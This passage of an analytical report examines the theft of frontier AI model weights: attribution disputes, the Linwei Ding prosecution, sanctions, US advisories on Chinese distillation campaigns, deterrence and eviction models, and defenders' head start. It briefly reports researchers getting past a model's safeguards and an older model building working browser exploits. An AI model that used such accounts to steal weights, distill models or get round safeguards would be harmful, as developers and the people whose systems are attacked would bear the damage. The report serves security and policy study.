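Huawei's laboratory replied the next day that it had developed the model independently and that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) also reports the lab's statement that Pangu was the first large model built entirely on Huawei's own Ascend chips. The choice of chips doesn't answer the accusation, because a company can continue training somebody else's weights on any chips. HonestAGI's code repository for the analysis later went offline, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir no neutral party could repeat the analysis. In February 2026, Zhang and Goldstein still listed the model's origin as unclear.

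The second accusation looked stronger at first but turned out to be weaker. On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of the South Korean company Sionic AI, suggested that another South Korean company, Upstage, had built Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, GLM-4.5-Air. KoreaTechDesk reported that the evidence was a 96.8% cosine similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that rescale the signals inside a model. But developers normally start all of these weights at 1, and the weights tend to stay positive. Two long lists of positive numbers that don't vary much will have a high cosine similarity even if the models are unrelated. *solar vs glm*, an analysis from Sionic AI's own code repository, concludes that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to decide whether one model derives from another.

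Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, called the similarity a statistical illusion and asked for an apology. On January 2 he presented the company's training logs and checkpoints (versions saved during training) to about 70 people from industry and government and around 2,000 online viewers, according to Digital Today. Those records were better evidence than the similarity score because they showed how the model developed during training. Upstage had good reason to open its files, since it had a reputation to defend and a publicly funded project at stake, but an intelligence service accused of running a stolen model could simply deny it.

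## What attribution, prosecution and sanctions achieve

Attribution means establishing who carried out or ordered a theft. A forensic watermark can show which server a stolen copy came from, but investigators still have to connect a person or an organization to the theft. If they do, the victim and its government can try to punish the thief, restrict what anyone does with the stolen copy, and deter the next theft. They may achieve one of these without the others, and their success depends largely on where the thief lives and does business.

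| Thief | Punishing the thief | Restricting the stolen copy | Deterring the next theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider in the developer's country | Prison, fines and damages | Police can seize devices and search accounts, but a hidden copy may remain | Plausible, because employees have a lot to lose |
| Foreign company that needs US customers, investors or chips | Damages and sanctions | A court can forbid sales in its own country | Possible if the company would lose enough business |
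| Anonymous leaker | Possible if someone identifies the leaker | None once strangers have the files | Weak if leakers expect to stay anonymous |
| State intelligence service | Indictments, usually without arrests | None | Uncertain, and mostly a matter of diplomacy |

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, Thiergart's example of an insider, joined Google as an engineer in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centers, so he already had access to much of what he took. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account between May 21, 2022 and May 2, 2023. He pasted the contents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips, its network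 cards and the software that turns thousands of chips into a supercomputer, but did not include model weights.

About three weeks after the first upload, the head of a Chinese startup emailed Ding about a job as chief technology officer, at roughly $14,800 a month plus a bonus and stock. By May 2023 Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about the job or the company.

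Google first noticed a later upload, which Ding made from China on December 2, 2023, when he sent more files to a second personal account. When a Google investigator questioned him on December 8, he said he wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had permanently deleted every copy. He did not mention the 1,000 files in the other account. On December 14 he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for January 7, and on December 26 he resigned. On about December 29, Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the earlier uploads.

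Google discovered the main theft about 19 months after it began and almost eight months after it ended. If Google had kept only the 90 days of logs that Mandiant describes as standard, every trace of the 2022 and 2023 uploads would have been gone. The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, the day before his flight. If Google had discovered the theft ten days later, he might have left before prosecutors could bring him to trial.

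In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft, each with a maximum sentence of 10 years, and seven of economic espionage, each with a maximum of 15, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* summarizes the judge's view of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

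Chhabria then sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The restitution equals about 13 months of the salary that the Chinese startup had offered. Business Today also reports a $25,000 fine, but *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts it at $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

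The espionage ruling shows how hard it can be to link a theft to a state. Prosecutors had the suspect, his devices, presentations in which he cited Chinese national policy, and his application to a government talent program in Shanghai, but they could not convince the judge that he meant to help the Chinese state. Investigators of a remote intrusion would usually have much less evidence.

The FBI seized Ding's devices and searched both cloud accounts a week later. Because Google ran the accounts, police had an unusually good chance of recovering the stolen data. But Ding had spent five months in China while the uploads were going on, and in December 2023 he downloaded the material to his own computer. He could have made another copy at any point. Prosecutors could convict him without proving that no such copy existed, and his signed promise of deletion had already proved false. If he had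 taken weights, Google would have had to assume that someone else could run the model.

### What a court can order

A developer can also sue under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. A judge can issue an injunction forbidding the defendant to use or disclose the secret, and can require steps to protect it, such as handing over files. In extraordinary circumstances, the judge can have officers seize a disk without warning the defendant, to stop the secret from spreading. The judge can also award damages, which can total up to three times the usual amount if the theft was willful and malicious.

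Weights fit the legal definition of a trade secret well, as long as the developer took reasonable measures to protect them and they remain secret. Publication weakens a trade secret claim. A court can still punish the leaker, but it is hard to accuse strangers of misusing a secret when they download a model that is already widely available online. An injunction is therefore most useful while only a few known people have the copy.

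An injunction binds the defendant, the defendant's employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them violate it. A judge can fine or jail people who disobey. That threat works on a company with offices, bank accounts or customers in the United States. If such a company built a product on stolen weights, a judge could order it to stop selling the product there, which would limit how it could use its copy. The same order would have little effect on a company that does all its business elsewhere, unless a foreign court chose to enforce it. A foreign intelligence service generally has immunity from such suits and would be unlikely to obey the order anyway.

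A court order can fail to recover files even when the court has jurisdiction over the people involved. In 2017 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Uber to do what it could to make its engineer Anthony Levandowski return more than 14,000 files taken from Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, and to account for everyone who had seen them. Levandowski refused to cooperate, citing his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him. The order did restrict what Uber could do with the material, which was probably what Waymo cared about most. Keeping the files out of one company's products would do much less for a developer worried about dangerous uses of its model.

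### Sanctions on people whom courts cannot reach

Foley & Lardner's *The First Use of Economic Sanctions to Target Intellectual Property Theft* notes that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when the thieves or their customers are abroad. Criminal cases against state-owned companies can also take many years. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned group, after 15 years, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. It dropped them "with prejudice", so it cannot bring the same charges again.

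Sanctions avoid some of these problems because the government doesn't need to arrest anyone or win a trial. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreigners who engage in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the government first used the act in February 2026, against the Russian businessman Sergey Zelenyuk, his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates.

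Peter Williams, an Australian employee of a US defense contractor, stole eight "zero-day exploits", techniques for breaking into software through flaws that have no patch yet. His case resembles a theft of weights in some ways. The U.S. Department of State's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) describes Operation Zero as a broker that openly offers such tools to customers including the Russian government. The sanctions on Operation Zero make it harder for the broker to do business, but they don't retrieve the exploits from anyone who has them.

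On October 19, 2026, the US government sanctioned Zhisuan under the same law, along with four entities connected to MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup program that had taken a 7% stake in Ding's company. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

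Punishing the investors may do more good than punishing Zhisuan, because other funds now have a reason to ask where a founder's technology comes from. But the sanctions came almost three years after Google found the theft. In that time, a thief could have used a stolen frontier model for as long as it stayed competitive.

Governments can also control exports of the weights themselves. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added the weights of the most powerful closed models to its export control list, so that sending them abroad would often require a license. Four months later it announced it would not enforce the rule. According to Chen and Li (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, the US government more recently used export controls to limit foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models for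 a time. License requirements mainly affect companies that intend to obey the law. A thief is already breaking several laws, so an export rule gives prosecutors another charge but doesn't make the theft harder.

### Naming six companies for distillation

No government has publicly accused a named company of stealing a frontier model's weights and then shown what the accusation achieved. The closest recent test is a dispute over distillation, which copies a model's abilities from its answers without stealing its weights. But the dispute involves the kinds of suspects and models that weight theft would, and the US government publicly said whom it held responsible.

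In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In April, a White House memo blamed mostly China-based actors. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the memo risked complicating President Trump's planned visit to Beijing. Lawfare, a US site on law and national security, doubted that the White House's plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. Just Security published a proposal to go further and apply existing legal powers in stages.

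On September 8, the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in an advisory titled *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies listed the American models that each company had targeted, the abilities it wanted and roughly when it did so. They said that Moonshot, for example, had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They also described how the companies hid behind resellers and "transfer stations", a gray market of intermediaries that disguise where requests come from.

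Most of that detail consists of conclusions that outsiders cannot check. Some of the dates also look wrong. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of targeted models includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. They may have mixed up an early campaign with data for later versions of DeepSeek's models. The discrepancy does little to clear DeepSeek, since the developers had their own evidence of distillation, but a company that wants to deny the charge can point to it.

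The agencies were more careful about the Chinese state, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* rightly distinguishes this from saying that the government directed them. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Chen and Li report that China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless, said distillation was common among developers everywhere, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on the allegations.

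Washington was slow to act. In June 2026, before the advisory, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which would require American exporters to get a license before supplying them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). By mid-October it had not listed any company over distillation (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On November 24 it added an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, but over suspected diversion of AI chips to China (*U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*, 2026).

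In November, a new Commerce Department rule restricted the companies' access to overseas data centers. OpenAI and Anthropic also tightened their defenses against distillation. Together these measures are delaying new models such as Z.AI's GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing.

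It is hard to say how much the public accusation contributed. The data-center rule limits computing whether or not a company distills, and the developers could have blocked suspicious accounts without the agencies' help. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after the agencies named the company, so the advisory did not stop it from releasing models.

The comparison also overstates what a government could do about stolen weights. A developer can refuse to answer a company that distills its model or, as the agencies recommend, subtly worsen the answers, but a company with the weights can run the model itself. Of the measures that hurt the six companies, only the limits on computing would also apply to stolen weights.

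### The decline in Chinese intrusions after 2014

The strongest historical evidence that naming and threatening a state can reduce theft comes from the United States and China. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking a labor union and American companies, including Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. None of the five has stood trial. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for serious hacking, and by late summer the press reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. On September 25, 2015, Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage.

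In *Red Line Drawn*, the security firm FireEye (2016) counted network break-ins by 72 groups that it believed were based in China. Active break-ins per month fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. If American pressure caused the whole decline, it reduced break-ins more than most security products could.

The timing supports only part of that explanation. FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement cannot have started it. The indictment fits the timing better, but so do changes inside China. Xi was reorganizing the military, bringing its hacking units under central control and running a campaign against corruption, which would have made it riskier for officers to hack companies for private gain. FireEye attributed the decline partly to these reforms, and also to public exposure of Chinese operations and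 US government action.

FireEye could also count only what it detected. It thought the remaining groups had become more focused and were still getting into corporate networks, so part of the decline may reflect fewer but better operations. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into that year, which suggests any restraint was partial or temporary. American pressure probably contributed, especially the threat of sanctions in 2015, but nobody can say how much.

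The drop in intrusions is less encouraging for protecting model weights than it seems. The 2015 agreement covered theft for commercial advantage but not espionage for national security, which both countries practice. An intelligence service that stole a frontier model for its own hacking or weapons research could argue that it had kept to the agreement. A fall from 60 intrusions to 10 also helps an economy more than it helps a single developer, who loses control of the model if even one intrusion succeeds.

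### When the threat of a penalty is enough

A thief who weighs costs against benefits will be deterred if

q × a × L > V

where q is the chance that the victim discovers the theft, a is the chance that, after a discovery, someone identifies the thief and enforces a penalty, L is the cost of that penalty to the thief, and V is what the model is worth to the thief. Late detection matters here because it raises q. If q is 0.5 and a is 0.3, the thief faces the penalty with a probability of 0.15, and the penalty has to exceed V ÷ 0.15, or about 6.7 times the value of the model.

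The numbers in this table are only examples, but they show how quickly the necessary penalty grows.

| Chance of discovery (q) | Chance of attribution and enforcement (a) | Overall chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 6.7 times V |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.27 | 3.7 times V |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 2.2 times V |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 100 times V |

Suppose a stolen model saves a company $200 million, roughly the training cost that RAND cited for Gemini Ultra. At the values in the top row, the penalty would have to exceed $1.3 billion. A ban on American investment in a startup fund is unlikely to cost that much. Losing access to overseas computing might, if it really doubled the time between a company's releases. But a penalty also depends on whether a government is willing to act, and in June 2026 the American government held back even though its panel had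 approved the blacklisting.

Every term in the formula tends to make a state intelligence service harder to deter. The service keeps the theft quiet, which lowers q. The victim's government may not want to reveal how it knows, which lowers a. And the most capable model in the world may be worth more to a state than any penalty short of a serious confrontation. The formula leaves out the cost of the operation, and a service that has to spend hundreds of millions of dollars to get in needs less discouragement. It also treats a small chance of a huge penalty as equal to a large chance of a modest one. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) concluded from research on ordinary crime that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, so a very large penalty with a 1% chance of being imposed may deter even less than the table implies.

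Deterrence has its best chance with insiders. V is the model's value to the person who decides whether to steal it, and an employee who copies weights for someone else gets a fee or a job rather than the full benefit of the model. If q is 0.5 and a is 0.3, deterring an employee who is offered $1 million takes a penalty they would consider worse than losing $6.7 million. Several years in prison and the end of a career at a leading AI company could be enough. Ding's sentence of less than a year probably would not be, although his conviction may harm him more than his time in prison. If enough employees refuse, even a state loses one of its easier ways to steal weights.

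The state can respond by paying the employee more, by getting them out of the country before anyone notices the theft, or by using hackers abroad whom it will never hand over. A developer can do little about most of this, but it can raise q for its own staff by keeping access records for years, as Google evidently did, and telling them that it does.

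## Shutting the intruder out before the next model is taken

The best argument for late detection is that developers keep making new models. An intruder who has copied one model and still has access can copy the next, so a developer that discovers the first theft may be able to prevent the second. To do that, it has to remove the intruder and close every route by which they could return, but it doesn't have to identify them or deter anyone.

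### How many models an eviction saves

Suppose an intruder copies a model on the day the developer finishes it, and call that day 0. The developer finishes another model every G days, the intruder copies each one the same day, and the developer evicts the intruder on day D. The number of models lost is then

1 + floor(D/G)

where "floor" means rounding down to a whole number. The 1 stands for the first model, which no eviction can bring back.

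If G = 120, the developer might finish six models on days 0, 120, 240, 360, 480 and 600. If D = 122, then D/G is about 1.02, which rounds down to 1. The developer loses two models and keeps four. If D = 400, D/G is about 3.33 and the developer loses four. These values of D are close to Mandiant's figures for typical and very long espionage intrusions, though Mandiant counts from the intruder's entry rather than from the first theft.

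Leading developers may release models less than 120 days apart. According to figures in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 around June 9 and Fable 5.1 around September 1, 84 days later. When releases are closer together, a slow eviction is more likely to leave the intruder in place to take the next model.

| Day of eviction | Models lost if G = 120 | Models lost if G = 84 |
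|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 122 | 2 | 2 |
| 400 | 4 | 5 |
| Never | 6 | 6 |

The exact day of eviction matters less than the formula implies. With G = 120, evicting the intruder saves the second model only if it happens before day 120. In practice, a training run produces checkpoints, and an intruder could take a nearly finished one on day 119. It might lack the last stages of training, but a well-equipped thief could carry out some of those.

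The example is also too pessimistic because each theft gives the developer another chance to notice. If the developer had a 30% chance of noticing each theft, and always evicted the intruder before the next model was ready, it would lose about 2.9 of the six models on average. Even fairly poor monitoring therefore helps against a thief who keeps coming back.

The most important assumption is that the eviction works. An intruder who gets back in can copy whatever the developer finished in the meantime, since the developer is probably still using those models. Someone evicted on day 122 who returns on day 300 and stays until day 400 ends up with the same four models as someone who never left. If an eviction on day 122 has a 70% chance of working, and an intruder who survives it eventually gets all six models, the expected loss is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2 models, compared with 2 if the eviction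 were certain to work.

### What an eviction involves

The developer first has to find out how the intruder got in. In 2025, software flaws were the most common way in, accounting for 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Kutscher estimates that attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. A developer that installs every patch on the first day may therefore already have an intruder, whom the patch will not remove. If the logs from the time of entry are gone, the developer may have to close every route the intruder could plausibly have used.

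The company also has to replace every password, key and login token that the intruder could have seen. That can be a long list, because intruders on a company's network equipment can read passwords as they pass through. Changing passwords isn't always enough. Some ransomware groups have exploited badly configured certificate systems to create administrator accounts that keep working after a password change, and a spy could do the same. If the company issues new passwords while the intruder is still listening on the network, the intruder gets those too.

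Any machine the intruder may have controlled needs rebuilding from a clean copy. The BRICKSTORM backdoor routinely survives reboots and standard cleanup, according to Kutscher, and the network devices it runs on have so little storage that investigators find few traces of it. For an AI developer, a thorough rebuild could mean taking part of a training cluster out of service, which is expensive. A company competing closely with rivals will be tempted to clean up only the machines it is sure were compromised.

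Some intruders get in through a supplier or an employee. Thieves have stolen keys from software suppliers and used them to break into their customers' systems. A developer can cancel such a key but can't rebuild the supplier's network. If the thief is an employee, rebuilding the servers doesn't help until the company identifies them.

### Two evictions that failed

In the spring of 2014, security staff at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, were watching an intruder move through their network. A congressional investigation later called this intruder Hacker X1. According to Krebs on Security (2016), X1 was getting close to the files from background checks for security clearances, and then installed software that records keystrokes on several database administrators' computers. OPM responded on May 27 with a coordinated cleanup that it called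 "the Big Bang", and it was confident that X1 was gone.

The timing had been a hard choice because an intruder removed before defenders have found every backdoor can return through one they missed, but an intruder left in place may reach the valuable files. An official quoted in the Daily Herald's *Missed opportunities to stop OPM cyber breach spelled out* said that by late May the danger of acting too early had passed and the danger of waiting was growing. An AI developer would face the same choice as its next model neared completion. It might avoid that choice by keeping the new weights off any system the intruder could have reached.

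OPM had missed a second intruder, Hacker X2, who had logged in with a contractor's credentials some weeks before the Big Bang cleanup and installed a backdoor. X2 took the background-check files in July and August 2014, personnel records in December and fingerprint data in early 2015, according to SecurityWeek. OPM found X2 only in April 2015, almost eleven months after the cleanup. Investigators believed X2 may have used manuals that X1 had stolen, which may have made the later thefts easier.

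The case also supports late detection, because OPM learned of the first theft before it lost its most sensitive files. At the time, 99% of users needed only a password to log in. Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016) quotes the investigators' conclusion that also requiring an identity card, once OPM knew what the hackers were after, could have "significantly delayed or mitigated" the later breach. The committee was judging in hindsight and was very critical of OPM, but its conclusion is plausible because X2 got in with someone else's login.

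In the second case, espionage hackers broke into a firewall at a US federal agency, probably in September 2025 and probably through two flaws that became public that month. Cisco's researchers call the hackers UAT-4356 and link them to ArcaneDoor, a 2024 spying campaign. The hackers installed a backdoor called FIRESTARTER before September 25, and it survived the agency's security patches (Paganini, 2026, *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*). Cisco explained that the backdoor sat in the base operating system, underneath the firewall software, and that upgrading to the fixed versions did not remove it.

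In March 2026 the hackers used the backdoor to get into the network again without exploiting either flaw, according to TechNadu's *Attackers Breach US Agency via Cisco Firepower and Secure Firewall Devices*. CISA discovered the backdoor when its monitoring picked up suspicious connections, CyberScoop reported. In April CISA ordered federal agencies to check their devices and then hard-reset them. About six months had passed since the patches, long enough for a developer that finishes a model every 120 days to complete at least one new model, which the returning hackers could have taken.

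Failed evictions are more likely to make the news than successful ones, so two cases are no basis for estimating how often evictions fail. They do show that a capable organization can be confident it has removed an intruder and be wrong. A developer that has evicted an intruder should probably treat its next model as at risk for a year or so.

### How fast a stolen model loses its lead

A stolen model gives the thief little advantage over rivals once an equally good model is free to download. If that took many years, a thief with one good copy would have little reason to come back.

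Raschka measured this with an index that scores old and new models on a common scale. For each major model with downloadable weights, Raschka looked up the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on November 4, 2026, matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day would have been ahead of downloadable models for about two months. By the same figures, a thief with Claude Fable 5 would have been ahead for at most 148 days.

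Closed models seem to keep their lead longer in hacking. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that the best downloadable model for cybersecurity in October was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), which puts it six to seven months behind closed models. The best closed models scored 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

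Other measurements don't agree on whether hacking is the exception. CAISI, the US government's AI evaluation center, found the earlier GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, comparable to a closed model from February on hacking and to one from December on overall ability, which makes the hacking gap shorter. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the hacking gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for public questions, deliberately or not, so two months is probably near the low end.

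With any of these figures, continued access is worth more to the thief than any single copy. In the example with G = 120, suppose each stolen model stays ahead of the free ones for 150 days. A thief evicted on day 122 made the last theft on day 120 and loses the lead by day 270. A thief evicted on day 400 keeps it until day 510, and one who copies all six models keeps it until day 750. So even an eviction after two thefts removes most of the time the thief would have spent ahead.

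A stolen model's lead could be longer than 150 days. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, and a thief who takes a model months before its release gains those months as well. The lead could also grow if American restrictions on computing and distillation keep slowing Chinese developers down, because the free models would take longer to catch up.

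### Old models can still do harm

Losing the lead matters to a company that wants to sell a stolen model, but it matters less to someone who wants to use one to break into computers, because a model can do that without being the best in the world.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested this with GLM-5.3, which was already months behind the leading models. Mozilla publishes the code of security fixes for its Firefox browser before the fixes reach users. The researchers had GLM-5.3 study that code, work out which flaws it repaired and build a web page that exploited them. The page would have copied a file from the computer of anyone who visited it with the then-current version of Firefox, even if they clicked on nothing. The attack worked on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26, for about $1,000 each, and the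 fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Getting that far cost more than $100,000 in preparation and experiments. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attempts against Google's Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending. The danger from an old model therefore depends partly on how well its targets are defended, but the Firefox result shows that it can last long after better models have appeared.

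Once anyone can download GLM-5.3, a criminal with a stolen model of similar ability can do little that other criminals can't. Most of the extra harm from the theft comes before then, while the thief has abilities that defenders have not prepared for.

Claude Mythos Preview illustrates the value of that early period. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged it similarly capable of building complete attacks, and they got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, and Epoch's index puts GLM-5.3 somewhat below Mythos Preview. Even so, defenders had about four months to repair software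 before a roughly comparable model was available to everyone. A thief who had copied Mythos Preview in April could have attacked during those months, while many of the vulnerabilities were still unrepaired.

Evicting an intruder does not take away the abilities a thief already has, but it can restore defenders' head start on the next model. That may be worth more if the next model is much more dangerous. This reasoning applies only to abilities that reach the free models. If developers everywhere held back some ability, such as expert help with biological weapons, a stolen copy that had it would remain unusually dangerous for as long as it existed.

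### Stealing the methods as well

An intruder who stays for months can also read the developer's code, research notes and internal messages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the valuable part of this material "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. A stolen training method can remain useful after a stolen model has been surpassed, because it can improve every model the thief trains afterward. One of their examples is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that learned this method before it was published could have made each of its later models more useful.

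One estimate is that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. This gives a rough upper limit on an intruder's gain if a developer's secret methods improve at that rate and the intruder reads all of them and would have discovered none independently. After reading them for 122 days, the intruder could train an equally good model with about 29% less computing power, and after 400 days, with about two-thirds less. The real gain would be smaller, since other researchers publish or rediscover many methods, and some lose their value within weeks, though others may stay valuable for years.

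Most criminals couldn't use a stolen method, but a leading state or a company that already trains its own models could. When the thief is one of these, counting stolen models understates the loss, and evicting the intruder early is worth more than the table shows.

Evicting an intruder protects methods less well than it protects weights. Some methods fit into a few lines of code, so stealing them requires no large transfer that might set off an alarm. Stolen weights can also reveal part of how the developer made them. Attackers can also get methods without breaking into the network. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human sources a highly feasible way for attackers at every skill level to do this, and an intelligence service that has just lost access to the network can still try to recruit an engineer.

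## Limiting what a stolen model can be used for

An intruder who loses access to a developer's network still has every model they copied. But much of the harm comes later, when someone uses a stolen model against a target, and a target that knows about the theft may be able to prepare. Governments can also try to limit the thief's computing power, and they can plan for the thief having the stolen models as well as its own.

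### EternalBlue and the WannaCry attack

The best test of whether a warning helps after a theft is the case of EternalBlue, a hacking tool the US National Security Agency (NSA) built to break into Windows computers through a flaw in Microsoft's software. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool. Goodin's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* cites a Washington Post report that NSA officials told Microsoft about the flaw once they learned of the theft. Microsoft released a patch on March 14, 2017, for every version of Windows it still supported. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14, and on May 12 attackers used a modified version to spread the ransomware WannaCry.

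The NSA could not get its tool back, but its warning gave computer owners 31 days to install the patch before anyone could download EternalBlue, and 59 days before WannaCry. Patched computers were safe from the tool. If the NSA had not noticed the theft, EternalBlue would probably have appeared online before Microsoft had a patch.

Many owners did not patch their computers in time. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The damage could have been worse had a security researcher not activated a kill switch on the evening of the attack.

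The National Audit Office found that before the WannaCry attack, the technology agency of England's National Health Service (NHS), NHS Digital, issued critical alerts in March and April telling organizations to patch their systems. WannaCry still affected at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other services. It also infected 603 other NHS organizations, nearly all doctors' practices, according to Digital Health's *NHS could have fended off Wannacry disruption says NAO report*. STV News' *Basic IT security 'could have prevented' NHS cyber attack* reports that the NHS cancelled an estimated 19,500 appointments and five hospitals had to divert ambulances.

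All the affected organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows, according to The Herald. NHS Digital had inspected 88 trusts before the attack and failed all of them, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

Goodin also reports that the NSA officials failed to tell the outside world how serious the flaw was. A blunter warning might have persuaded more people to hurry. It probably would not have been enough in England, because hospitals there had already received critical alerts and nobody was checking whether they acted on them.

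Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained that governments were "stockpiling" software flaws they often could not protect (Fortune, 2017). If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, owners would have had much longer to install the patch, and the thieves would have stolen a weaker tool. Similarly, an AI developer whose model is good at finding flaws can let software makers use it before anyone steals it. If the model is later stolen, the developer only has to tell them to hurry their fixes.

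### Why a stolen model is harder to prepare for

The NSA knew which flaw EternalBlue exploited, so it could tell Microsoft what to repair. A developer whose model has been stolen doesn't know which flaws the thief will look for. But it still has the model, and defenders can use it to search for flaws in the software they want to protect. They may also have more computing power than the thief, help from the people who wrote the software, and source code that the thief can't read.

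They still have to be very thorough. Suppose a program has n flaws that the model is able to find. Defenders find and repair each one with probability d before the thief attacks, and the thief finds each one with probability t. If all these chances are independent, the probability that the thief finds at least one unrepaired flaw is

1 − (1 − t(1 − d))ⁿ

With 20 flaws and a thief who finds half of them, the results are:

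| Share of flaws that defenders repair in time (d) | Chance that the thief finds one they missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 10% |

The independence assumption makes this too pessimistic. Two people using the same model will tend to find the same flaws, so those defenders miss are likely to be hard for the thief to find too. But d counts only flaws that defenders have repaired on the target's own computers, and finding a flaw is often the quick part. Someone then has to confirm it, write a repair, test it and release it, and the target has to install it.

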